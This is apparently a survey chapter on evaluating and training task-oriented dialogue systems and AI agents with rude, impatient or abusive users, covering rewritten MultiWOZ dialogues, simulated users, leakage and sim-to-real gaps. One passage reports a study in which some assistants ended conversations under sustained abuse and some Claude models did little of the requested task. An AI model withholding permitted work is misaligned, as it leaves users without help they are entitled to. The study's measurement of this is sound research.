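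### What counts as a good reply to abuse

A booking test assumes that the agent should always complete the booking. This is fair when the customer is curt, impatient or sarcastic, since none of these is a reason to stop helping. It is less clearly fair when the customer keeps insulting the agent. The agent might then ask for a civil tone, pass the customer to a person or end the conversation, and companies will differ on which response they want. A test that checks only the final state of the database will fail an agent that hands over or leaves before making the booking.

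In earlier experiments on 60 τ-bench tasks, Shim and colleagues let agents transfer customers to a human. Over 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini did so 17 times with cooperative users and 87 times with impatient ones. Agents used the option so often that it would have dominated the results, so the researchers removed it, along with eight tasks in which a transfer was the correct solution. This makes the main test a better measure of task skills. But transferring a furious customer can be sensible, and a company that allows transfers can't predict from these scores how often its agent will make them.

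Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, avoided a single score for success. They sent eight models a harmless request, such as help with code, followed by four increasingly hostile messages that ended in sustained abuse. Each model went through 48 such conversations in July 2026. Three language models then judged several features of each reply separately:

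- whether the assistant ended the exchange without offering any way to resume
- whether it stepped back for now, for example by pausing
- whether it offered further help
- whether it did any work related to the task
- whether it objected to the user's tone

In reply to the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in 24 of the 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did, but the two Claude models rarely did any of the task. Claude Fable 5 offered further help every time but did some of the task in only seven replies, and Claude Opus 4.8 did some in eight. GPT-5.5 did some in 38 replies and Grok 4.5 in 44.

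The judge models' labels matched human ones well for ending the exchange (F1 of 0.84) but less well for temporary withdrawal (0.64 to 0.68). "Some work" means any relevant content, correct or not.

No assistant ended the conversation in its first three replies. Assistants ended it in four of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth replies. A test that stopped after one insult would have found no difference between the models on this measure. When the user stayed frustrated but made no personal insults, assistants ended one of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 on the same tasks when the abuse escalated. Guey and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

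But the user's messages were a fixed script, so this test has the same fault as a rewritten transcript. The abuse continues even if the assistant solved the problem in its first reply, and the user keeps writing after the assistant has said goodbye. An assistant that offers to help "when you are ready" never gets the chance to do so. With a simulator, some users could calm down and repeat the request while others stayed abusive, and the tester could check whether the assistant resumed the work.

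Testers also need to decide before the test when an assistant may leave the conversation. They could reasonably count leaving a curt or frustrated user as a failure, and report departures after repeated insults or threats separately from the success rate. The choice can change which model looks best. Grok 4.5 did far more work under sustained abuse than Claude Fable 5, but Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 of 48 replies and always left the offer of help open.

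## Training on rewritten dialogues

Developers who find that harsh users lower a system's score can add harsh dialogues to its training data. In 2022, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the human rewrites and used it to rewrite the user turns in the rest of MultiWOZ 2.2. This came to about 6,900 dialogues if they used only the training portion, or 8,900 if they used the whole collection. They added the results to the original training data, trained all six systems on the mixture, and tested them on the 1,573 dialogues that people had rewritten.

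Each new training dialogue pairs a rude user turn with the unchanged reply that a human clerk gave to the polite version. This teaches the system to deal with the request and ignore the tone.

All six Combined scores on the harsh dialogues rose. PPTOD gained the most, rising from 78.4 to 85.2 and recovering almost half of the 14.7 points it had lost to harsh users.

### Better wording but no more completed tasks

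Combined can be split into a task part (the average of Inform and Success) and a wording part (BLEU). For PPTOD, the task part hardly moved:

before: (71.1 + 52.3) × 0.5 = 61.7

after: (74.8 + 48.4) × 0.5 = 61.6

BLEU rose from 16.7 to 23.6, so the whole gain came from wording. The same is true of the other five systems.

| System | Change in Inform | Change in Success | Task part | BLEU | Change in Combined |
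|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | −1.2 | −2.2 | 62.7 → 61.0 | 16.0 → 19.3 | +1.6 |
| LABES | +2.1 | −3.4 | 61.6 → 60.9 | 16.8 → 19.3 | +1.8 |
| MinTL | +2.3 | −3.7 | 62.7 → 62.0 | 17.4 → 21.3 | +3.2 |
| UBAR | −1.1 | −0.7 | 71.4 → 70.5 | 12.4 → 13.5 | +0.4 |
| AuGPT | +1.6 | −2.6 | 61.8 → 61.3 | 15.9 → 17.5 | +1.1 |
| PPTOD | +3.7 | −3.9 | 61.7 → 61.6 | 16.7 → 23.6 | +6.8 |

(Rounding in the published scores explains why UBAR's two parts add up to a gain of 0.2.)

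The task part fell slightly in every system, but most of the falls could be chance. PPTOD's gain on Inform and its loss on Success are both probably real, since the standard error on 1,573 pairs would be about 1.1 points if a fifth of the dialogues changed their result. After the extra training, PPTOD offered a suitable hotel or train more often, but when it did, it gave every requested detail only 65% of the time, down from 74%.

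The taxi request from the hotel guest ("From the hotel. Where else?") shows the same pattern. Before the extra training, none of the six systems booked a taxi. Afterwards, four did. Only PPTOD and UBAR gave both the type of car and the contact number, as the human clerk had. AuGPT left out the number and MinTL left out both. LABES still didn't book a taxi and replied that it couldn't find a train.

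Hu and colleagues noticed that Success fell while BLEU rose. They read replies, found that the systems still had difficulty giving the requested information, and concluded that simple data augmentation is not enough to handle harsh users. Even so, they describe the method as improving all six systems, which is true only of the Combined score.

T5 may have caused some of the drop in Success. If it left "and what's the postcode?" out of a user turn, the clerk's recorded reply would still contain the postcode. A system trained on many such pairs would learn a weaker link between asking for a detail and getting it. Nobody has tested this, but comparing the details requested in T5's rewrites with those in the originals would be easy.

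The rise in BLEU also has more than one possible cause. Before the extra training, several systems answered rude turns with apologies and error messages, which the human clerks rarely wrote, so learning to ignore the tone would bring the systems' wording closer to the clerks'. But four of the six systems ended up with a higher BLEU on the harsh dialogues than they originally had on the polite ones (4.7 points higher for PPTOD). Harshness therefore can't have been the only thing lowering their scores, and part of the gain may come from more training on the same clerks' replies.

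The scores for PPTOD and AuGPT before augmentation came from the developers' published versions, but the versions trained on rewrites had gone through another training run. Any difference in that run could also have affected the scores.

### What fifty dialogues can show

The results from human judges were slightly better. Success on the harsh dialogues rose from 70% to 72% for UBAR and from 64% to 68% for PPTOD, net gains of one and two dialogues in a sample of 50.

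Gains this small are not evidence of improvement. Even if no dialogue got worse, McNemar's exact test would give p = 1 for UBAR and p = 0.5 for PPTOD. If four of PPTOD's dialogues improved and two got worse, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 13.5. That range includes the 3.9-point fall the scoring program found, so the two evaluations don't contradict each other. If results changed at that rate, a study would need nearly 600 dialogues to have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gain.

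The judges' ratings of how well the system understood the user rose from 4.47 to 4.55 for UBAR and from 4.32 to 4.52 for PPTOD. PPTOD had scored 4.64 on the original dialogues, so it regained more than half of what it had lost. This fits its higher Inform score and suggests that the training helped it recognise what rude users wanted, though Hu and colleagues don't report how much the ratings varied.

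### How the test leaked into the training data

Hu and colleagues trained T5 to produce rude text using the same corpus that they later used as the test, and they don't mention holding out any of it.

The retrained systems were not trained on the test turns themselves, because T5 rewrote other dialogues. But T5 had learned the eight writers' habits, such as calling the clerk "CSA", and could reproduce them in the training data, along with whole phrases. MultiWOZ contains many similar requests, so after training on one writer's insult about a Tuesday train to Cambridge, T5 may add nearly the same insult to a request for another Tuesday train. The retrained systems had therefore been trained on imitations of the test turns, while the systems they were compared with had not.

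The leak should make the training look more effective than it is. The task part of the score didn't rise even with that advantage, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing. The gains in Inform are more doubtful, because they might shrink or disappear with rude users written by someone else.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant measured how much a model can depend on having seen a writer before. They trained BERT on three benchmarks written by crowd workers and compared its accuracy on items by writers absent from the training data with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of unseen writers. On the other two benchmarks, it was lower in about half the cases.

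Geva and colleagues tested whether models were less accurate on questions from unseen writers simply because those questions were harder. They moved 10% to 30% of each of the most prolific writers' items into the training data. Accuracy on those writers' remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not inherently too hard. It barely changed on MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found a similar effect in questions about television clips, where accuracy fell in nine of ten trials that kept one writer out of the training data.

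Harsh rewrites may lead to smaller drops than these. The writers of exam questions also wrote the answer options, so their habits could reveal the right answer. A rewriter's habits, such as a favourite insult, don't reveal which train the customer wants. But with only eight writers, some drop is still likely.

### A clean split

A fair test of this kind of training has to keep three things apart:

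1. **Dialogues.** The test dialogues should come from MultiWOZ's official test portion. Neither their originals nor their rewrites should appear in the training data of the rewriting model or the dialogue systems.
2. **Writers.** If five people write the pairs that train the rewriting model, three others should write the test, and the two groups shouldn't see each other's work.
3. **Styles.** At least one kind of harshness, such as sarcasm, should appear only in the test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether practice with impatient users helps with sarcastic ones.

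Adding T5's rewrites nearly doubles the number of dialogues, and the extra training could itself improve a system. One control system should therefore train on the originals repeated to the same total, and another on the originals plus neutral rewrites. If all three systems improve equally, the harshness contributed nothing. Each system also needs to be tested on the polite originals.

The 2022 corpus could still provide a partial answer with little effort if it records who wrote each dialogue. Researchers could train T5 on seven writers' dialogues, use it to rewrite the training data, test on the eighth writer's dialogues, and repeat this for each writer. They would also have to remove the originals of the test dialogues from the training data.

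### Fine-tuning a tool agent with impatient users

Shim and colleagues trained an agent on whole conversations with their simulated users. They had GPT-4.1-mini help these users with goals from MultiWOZ's training set and kept the conversations in which it succeeded. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict each of GPT-4.1-mini's steps, including its messages and function calls.

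They made three versions of the agent, each trained on 1,308 conversations. The first learned only from cooperative users. In the second, 40% of the conversations had cooperative users and 15% had each of four difficult types. The third kept the 40% with cooperative users but raised the share with users who sent incomplete messages to 30% and cut the other three difficult types to 10% each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

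| Users in the test | Trained on cooperative users only | Equal mix of difficult users | More incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| Impatient | 85.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Off-topic | 83.1 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Asking for unavailable services | 61.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Average | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 |

These gains are in completed bookings, which makes them more meaningful than a rise in BLEU. But about 60% of the improvement in the average has little to do with harshness. It comes from users who ask for something the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking function has no seat option. In these conversations, the agent trained only on cooperative users tended to look up the same documentation repeatedly.

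Training on the equal mix raised success with impatient users by 4.5 points. The percentages are consistent with 356 attempts per condition, as in the main experiment. If those attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gain is likely but not certain. The gap in success between cooperative and impatient users narrowed from 6.5 points to 3.9. The equal mix contained only about 196 conversations with impatient users, so even a small amount of such training data may help.

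The test users came from the same simulator as the training users, so they got angry for the same reasons and in the same ways. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to handle this simulator's impatient users. Testing the agent with a different simulator would show how much of that skill is general.

### Whether it helps with other users

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a test of that kind. A language model repeatedly edited a program that writes personalities for simulated customers, and the researchers kept the versions whose customers behaved most like real people. For example, one customer types with one hand on a crowded train and gives out details one at a time. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Gemma-4-31B on successful conversations with both these customers and standard simulated ones, and another on conversations with the standard ones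 alone. They then tested both versions on the difficult users that He and colleagues had designed.

The added variety helped little with impatient users. In retail, both versions succeeded in 20.0% of tasks. In air travel, success rose from 30% to 50%, but the test appears to have had only 20 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks. When the researchers trained on both domains together, the scores were 26.7% and 28.0%, a difference of about one task in 60. The largest gain in retail was with confused users, from 27.5% to 40.0%.

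The same study also tested the agents on people. Thirty-six participants held 239 chats without knowing which agent they had. The agent trained on varied customers succeeded in 36.4% of chats, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. The standard error of this difference is about six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the task gave a stronger result, with the odds of success about twice as high for the agent trained on varied customers, compared with 1.4 times as high without the adjustment. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with that agent and 18.6% with the other.

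This study comes closest to showing that practice with difficult simulated users helps with real people, but the participants were paid to play a role and weren't actual angry customers. At each turn, cards on the screen showed a cooperative and a resistant option, which participants could follow or ignore, using their own words. The study didn't measure success separately for participants who became rude.

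Another experiment used simulated users who were impatient but not rude. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before generating an image. The simulated users answered only a limited number of questions, and the assistant didn't know the limit. It earned a reward for recovering details missing from the request. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference picture more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This comparison doesn't show how much the simulated users' limited patience contributed, but it does show that asking only what matters, a useful habit with impatient people, can carry over from simulated users to real ones.

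Only one of these studies trained on rewritten messages and tested on messages from real customers. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used 13,000 opening messages from customers to human agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote them in a blunter, less grammatical style, so that a polite request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" It also produced a more formal version of each message. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to identify what the customer wanted and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

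Training on the blunt rewrites alone lowered accuracy by 2.6% relative to training on the originals, and training on the formal rewrites alone lowered it by 1.8%. Training on both sets plus the originals raised it by 2.9%. If the original accuracy was 80%, that gain would be about 31 messages, but the 80% is a guess because Zhang and Yu give relative changes.

The combined set also contained about three times as many messages, and no control repeated the originals or added neutral rewrites. No version combined the originals with only the blunt rewrites, as Hu and colleagues' method would. By the researchers' ratings, the combined messages were on average 44.5% more polite than the originals, so bluntness is unlikely to explain the gain. Variety or quantity is a more plausible explanation. The result is still a useful warning against replacing polite training data with harsh rewrites.

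Zhang and Yu also tried leaving the model unchanged and having Claude rewrite blunt messages in the style of the training data before the model received them. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed clues to what the customer wanted.

### Side effects on polite users

A system trained to handle rude customers could become worse at serving everyone else. Hu and colleagues don't report their retrained systems' scores on the original, polite dialogues, so their study can't rule this out.

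The later experiments are more reassuring. Shim and colleagues replaced 60% of their agent's cooperative training conversations with difficult ones, and it still did at least as well with cooperative users. Gemma-4-31B's success rate with standard simulated customers rose from 67.5% to 75.0% in retail and stayed at 65.0% in air travel. These tests are too small to rule out a loss of a point or two, but they show no sign of a serious one.

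Nobody has measured whether the training makes agents apologise more. Shim and colleagues counted apologies only for models they hadn't fine-tuned. The training could have this effect, because their small agent learned by imitating GPT-4.1-mini, which apologised in 14% of its MultiWOZ messages to impatient users and 1% of those to cooperative ones. Training on the varied customers in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* made chats longer, averaging 15.2 turns instead of 13.5. A careful agent that makes fewer unwanted changes may be worth the extra turns, but impatient customers might give up before the chat ends.

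Hu and colleagues' method carries the opposite risk. Their systems learned from clerks' replies to polite customers, so the new data doesn't show how to respond to a justified complaint. If a customer writes "You've given me the wrong train again, you idiot", the system should correct the mistake and ignore the insult.

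## How rewritten users differ from real ones

The people who wrote Hu and colleagues' harsh rewrites did not need the service themselves. They imagined a mood and kept the customer in it whatever the clerk did. Real users usually get angry for a reason, which affects when they are rude, what they ask for and whether they stay in the conversation.

### When people become rude

For *EmoWOZ*, Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021) had workers label the emotion in every user turn of MultiWOZ. The users in MultiWOZ dealt with a competent human clerk and had little to be annoyed about, so the researchers also paid people to look up information with a dialogue program that often failed. The program completed 55% of tasks at first, when tested with a simulated user, and 73% by the end, as judged by people. The combined collection has 11,434 dialogues and 83,617 labelled user turns.

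According to *Context-Dependent Embedding Utterance Representations for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023), 70.1% of these turns are neutral, 21.0% are satisfied, and 6.1% are dissatisfied, meaning the user is unhappy with the system but civil. Another 0.2%, or about 170 turns, are abusive. Even if each abusive turn came from a different dialogue, fewer than 2% of dialogues would contain one. In the harsh rewrites, at least half of the user turns in every dialogue are impolite.

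The labels exaggerate this contrast. Feng and colleagues had no category for turns that are rude but unemotional, such as bare orders, and many of the rewrites are like this. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which describes a newer collection of customer service conversations, also points out that a politely worded complaint could be labelled "apologetic". Harsh turns therefore make up more than 0.2%, but these data can't show how much more.

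They are more informative about when people become abusive. The "abusive" label covers insults to the system when it hasn't met the user's goal. Feng and colleagues also considered a category for insults made without reason but found too few examples to include it. A customer who insults the clerk after an argument with a spouse, as in one of the writers' scenarios, would belong in that category.

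*From Chatter to Matter* (2023) gives a typical example. A user asks for a good restaurant near Macy's in New York, and the program, which only has data on Cambridge, answers "You are more than welcome!" The user asks whether it can help and gets an address and phone number in Cambridge. The user writes "your horrible and not helpful at all" only after this second reply.

This insult contains no request. *From Chatter to Matter* proposes replacing such turns with insults from ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse aimed at chatbots, to create more training data for emotion-recognition programs. "Are you an idiot" would fit the conversation just as well. The turns in a harsh rewrite can't be swapped this way, because most of them also have to convey part of the request. A system's ability to find a departure time among the rewrite's insults is therefore weak evidence that it can work out from earlier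 turns what it did wrong, as it must with the real user.

### How annoyed people write

Researchers check that a rewrite keeps every detail of the original, but annoyed users often leave details out. Feng and colleagues found that users wrote shorter and simpler sentences to a program than to a human clerk, and that a badly performing program discouraged them from saying much.

Two conversations in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* show how GPT-4o differs from human users. In one, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant answers "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needs eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, writes full sentences, says it doesn't remember the order number, and finishes in three. In the other, the agent opens the wrong booking. The participant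 writes "Wrong reservation" and then repeats it, while GPT-4o apologises and lets the agent continue with a different part of the task.

Harsh rewrites can be longer than the original messages, as when the hotel guest's request for a taxi grew from six words to ten. Extra words can distract a system, so long rewrites may make the test too hard. But keeping every detail makes the test too easy, and this may matter more. In Shim and colleagues' experiment, impatient users lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success much more when they also sent incomplete messages.

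The vocabulary differs too. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* examined customer service messages written between September and November 2025 on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with an online shop. Frequent terms included "refund", "missing item", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up". "Hurry" is also among the most frequent words in Hu and colleagues' rewrites, so the eight writers seem to have guessed correctly how impatient people talk. Their list also includes "job" and "better", which probably come from reproaches to the clerk, but it has no word for a faulty purchase.

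The Kuaishou customers were often angry about something that had already gone wrong, and they wanted it fixed. The tourists in the rewritten dialogues are angry but still want a hotel or a train, because a paired test keeps the original request. The test therefore leaves out requests for refunds and corrections, which may be what angry customers most often ask for.

Real logs are incomplete too. Before publishing the Kuaishou data, the researchers used a language model to remove messages it judged harmful, such as hate speech, so the harshest ones are missing. They also selected 200 users to represent different patterns of behaviour, so readers can't tell from the data what share of all customers are angry. Feng and colleagues note that customer service logs are rarely public. A company can measure how its own customers behave, but outside researchers usually have to rely on substitutes.

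Some annoyed users leave. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 735 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. In each one, the user disengaged after eight exchanges. Language models read them one exchange at a time and predicted whether the user would stop there. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right point in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 3.9%. Picking one of the eight exchanges at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

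A rewritten customer never leaves before the transcript ends. A system can therefore be scored as successful for giving the requested phone number in its last reply, after a real customer would have gone elsewhere.

### People in place of the simulator

In two studies from 2026, people replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people in the United States worked through 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. *Lost in Simulation* recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each did four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The table compares the human participants with simulated users, using only GPT-4o as the simulated user for the first study.

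| Share of user turns with | Study | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertainty, such as "I think" | Same study | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| A change of plan | Same study | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Polite wording | *Lost in Simulation* | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| A question | Same study | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Both studies found that simulated users were too polite. The first also found that they wrote too much, but in the second, they wrote about as many words per turn as people did.

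In the first study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. With three human conversations per task, the standard error of the human figure is about two points, so a gap of 14 points is not due to chance. But 77.8% was the highest result among 31 models, and the typical gap was smaller. With four models trained specially to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. The researchers think these models were too weak to follow the instructions for the role.

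The 14-point difference probably came mainly from people leaving out details and making mistakes, rather than from impatience. The human conversations contained little open anger. In a comparison on 50 of the tasks, only 1.3% of human turns contained words of frustration or other strong emotion, the same share as for the standard simulated user.

*Lost in Simulation* supports this explanation. Researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and judged that the user had caused the failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The experiment itself may have caused some of the human mistakes, because participants had to read what they had ordered from a sheet of instructions and could misread it, whereas a real customer would already know.

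Simulated users made some tasks look harder and others easier. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American users. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%. Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), making the task look harder than it is.

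Making simulated users more realistic has proved difficult. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But the share of turns with emotional words also fell, from 1.3% to 0.7%, and the overall score for resemblance to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

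Jeong and colleagues instead changed a model's hidden states, much as He and colleagues did to create impatient users. They looked for a direction that separates a user's view of a conversation from an assistant's. Shifting the model in that direction made its requests much shorter and more casual. In a maths tutoring test, however, it exaggerated the simulated student's intended behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. An impatient user created by steering could be exaggerated in the same way.

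The human participants in these studies were also playing a role, since they were paid to pursue somebody else's refund and lost nothing if it never arrived. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* acknowledges this limitation. It also reports using GPT-5 to reject conversations in which the participant had not made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. This check might have removed people who gave up in disgust along with those who didn't try. The two studies are therefore good evidence of how people phrase requests when little is at stake, but weak evidence of how they behave when angry.

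### A customer who is never satisfied

Researchers who can't easily make a simulated user realistic at least need measures that detect when it isn't. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by adding ten known faults to simulated users. These users worked with agents on projects such as apps, games and designs, pursuing goals taken from recorded sessions with real people.

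One fault in the simulated users closely resembles a harsh rewrite. The program that summarised each real user for the simulator treated that person's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait. The simulated user then distrusted every new agent and kept asking for corrections, even when the work met all the requirements.

Zhou and colleagues ran each session with and without the fault and checked whether existing measures scored the faulty version lower. Three of the four sets of measures from earlier studies detected the permanently dissatisfied user. The set from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* missed it, along with the other nine faults. Zhou and colleagues also designed a new set, which detected all ten, but they had chosen the faults themselves, so other faults would be a fairer test.

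Detection was much harder when only some users had the fault. The researchers mixed faulty users into groups of sound ones and calculated how often a measure scored an entirely sound group above a mixed one. Guessing would give 50%. When half of the users were permanently dissatisfied, the best measure ranked the groups correctly 98% of the time. When only one in ten was, this fell to 67%. A benchmark could therefore contain quite a few implausibly angry customers without anyone noticing from the overall scores.

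The new set includes a measure that would be useful for harsh rewrites. It compares how often users respond negatively after an agent's error and after other replies:

reaction to errors = share of negative responses after an error − share of negative responses otherwise

score = 100 × (1 − |simulated reaction − real reaction| ÷ 2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that real users respond negatively to 70% of errors and 30% of other replies. Their reaction is the difference, 0.4. A rewritten customer who responds negatively 90% of the time in both cases has a reaction of zero. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.4 ÷ 2) = 80, which is high for a customer who doesn't react to errors at all. Researchers should therefore report both reactions as well as the score. They would also need to redefine "negative", because Zhou and colleagues count reports of faults and requests for changes, which can be polite.

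Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that the one that behaved most like real users was not the best at ranking agents. That simulator, which used Claude Sonnet 5, scored 87 out of 100 for how closely it matched real users as a group. An older method, SimulatorArena, scored 79, but its ranking of nine agents was closer to the ranking based on real users' reactions.

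The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of agents:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. If there were no ties, SimulatorArena's τ of 0.67 means that it ordered 30 pairs correctly and six incorrectly, while the Sonnet 5 simulator's τ of 0.44 means that it ordered ten incorrectly. The difference of four pairs could be chance, but it is a reason to check rankings directly instead of inferring them from how realistic the users seem.

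### What a score can support

How realistic a test must be depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. A low score on harsh rewrites could show that a system has a weakness. It could also help show that one system is more robust than another, or help predict how often a system will fail for real users.

Showing that a system has a weakness takes the least evidence. The harsh rewrite must keep the request intact, and the system must fail on it repeatedly but succeed on a neutral rewrite of similar length. The harsh version only has to be something a user could plausibly write. Krone and colleagues' test with requests in capitals, for example, exposed a fault worth fixing, even though nobody had counted how many people type that way. But a system that passes the test may still fail with angry people who write differently.

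Researchers comparing the robustness of two systems must decide whether to measure how much each system's score falls on the harsh rewrites or how high it remains. Of the six systems in 2022, AuGPT had the smallest fall in Combined score but also the lowest score on the harsh rewrites. UBAR fell further but still scored highest. A company with many angry customers should prefer UBAR, while a researcher studying sensitivity to tone would find AuGPT more interesting.

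PPTOD lost 13.8 points on Success and UBAR lost 6.6, a difference of 7.2 points. If a third of each system's dialogues changed their result and the changes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about two points. PPTOD was therefore almost certainly more fragile on these rewrites. To show that it is also more fragile with other rude users, the order of the systems would have to stay the same with other writers and other kinds of harshness, and ideally with some real messages.

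Of the uses for these tests, predicting how often real users will encounter failures has the most requirements. The harsh inputs have to resemble real ones in the respects that affect the system, and researchers need to know how common each style is and have a measure of success that customers would agree with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that τ-bench scored as successes.

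### From a test score to a failure rate

If a company knows how common each style is among its users, it can combine the test scores into one estimate:

overall success = sum over styles of (share of dialogues in that style × success in that style)

UBAR's Success was 68.3% on the originals and 61.7% on the harsh rewrites. Suppose that 5% of real dialogues are harsh:

0.95 × 68.3 + 0.05 × 61.7 = 67.97

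The success rate falls by 6.6 points among harsh users but by only 0.33 points overall. In 10,000 dialogues, that is 33 extra failures, all among the 500 with harsh users. The standard error of the overall rate is almost half a point, so the company would not notice the drop unless it tracked harsh dialogues separately.

The 5% share is an assumption. EmoWOZ suggests that open abuse is rarer than this, while curt messages are probably more common. A company can estimate its own share by having people label a random sample of its dialogues. If 50 of 1,000 are harsh, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%, and UBAR's overall loss would be between 0.25 and 0.43 points.

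Different styles need separate shares, as another invented example shows:

| Style | Share of dialogues | Loss in success (points) | Effect on overall success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 10% | 1 | −0.10 |
| Impatient | 4% | 4 | −0.16 |
| Insulting | 1% | 10 | −0.10 |
| All harsh styles | 15% | | −0.36 |

Curtness causes as many additional failures as insults do, because it is ten times as common. A test set with equal numbers of each style would show an average loss of five points. Multiplying that by the 15% of dialogues that are harsh gives an overall loss of 0.75 points, more than twice the correct figure. Hu and colleagues' corpus probably also overrepresents severe rudeness, since dialogues that were too polite went back for revision.

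The calculation also assumes that harsh users make the same requests as everyone else and that their number doesn't depend on the system. Neither is likely if people get angry because the system has failed them. Comparing angry and calm customers in a company's logs won't solve this, because the angry ones were already having more trouble. A better estimate starts with the error:

extra failures = share of dialogues with an error × share of those users who get angry × (recovery rate with calm users − recovery rate with angry users)

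Suppose a system makes an error in 20% of dialogues, and the user gets angry in a quarter of those. If it recovers in half of the calm conversations and 40% of the angry ones, anger causes extra failures in 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5% of dialogues. Halving the errors would halve this figure and also prevent failures among users who stayed calm. A fixed rewrite can't measure these recovery rates, because its user is angry before the system does anything. A simulated user who reacts to errors could be used to estimate them if its reactions resembled those of real users.

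Tone may also matter less than who the users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, agents succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. That 11.2-point gap is larger than UBAR's loss on harsh rewrites, though the two figures come from different tasks and agents and aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that tests only for rudeness could miss a larger problem among polite customers.

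### Checking rewrites against real messages

A small collection of real harsh messages is enough to check some of these assumptions. The messages should come from the service where the system will be used. They should be sampled at random, because staff asked for examples tend to remember the most extreme ones. Someone also has to remove personal details and record what each customer wanted.

Researchers can check how closely the rewrites resemble real messages by training a classifier to tell them apart, then testing it on messages held out of training. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are similar in the features it can detect. With 200 held-out messages of each kind, an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is consistent with guessing. Researchers should first replace names, times and products with placeholders and compare similar requests. Otherwise, the classifier can separate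 the sets by topic, for example if the real messages are about refunds and the rewrites are about trains.

An accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier can detect a difference. Researchers can test this by checking whether it separates obviously artificial rewrites from real messages. A language model can also act as the judge. Jeong and colleagues built such a judge to rate messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they reveal information. It rated a synthetic message higher than a real one in only 12% of pairs, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

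A classifier may distinguish rewritten users from real ones by features that don't affect the system being tested, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily make the rewrites useless. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated and human users on 50 tasks and found a long dash in 59% of the standard simulated user's turns and 1.7% of human turns. A classifier could separate the two by the dashes alone, but an agent probably books a flight equally well with or without them. Missing details are a more serious difference. Researchers should therefore identify the features the classifier uses, correct them in the rewrites and see whether the systems' scores change.

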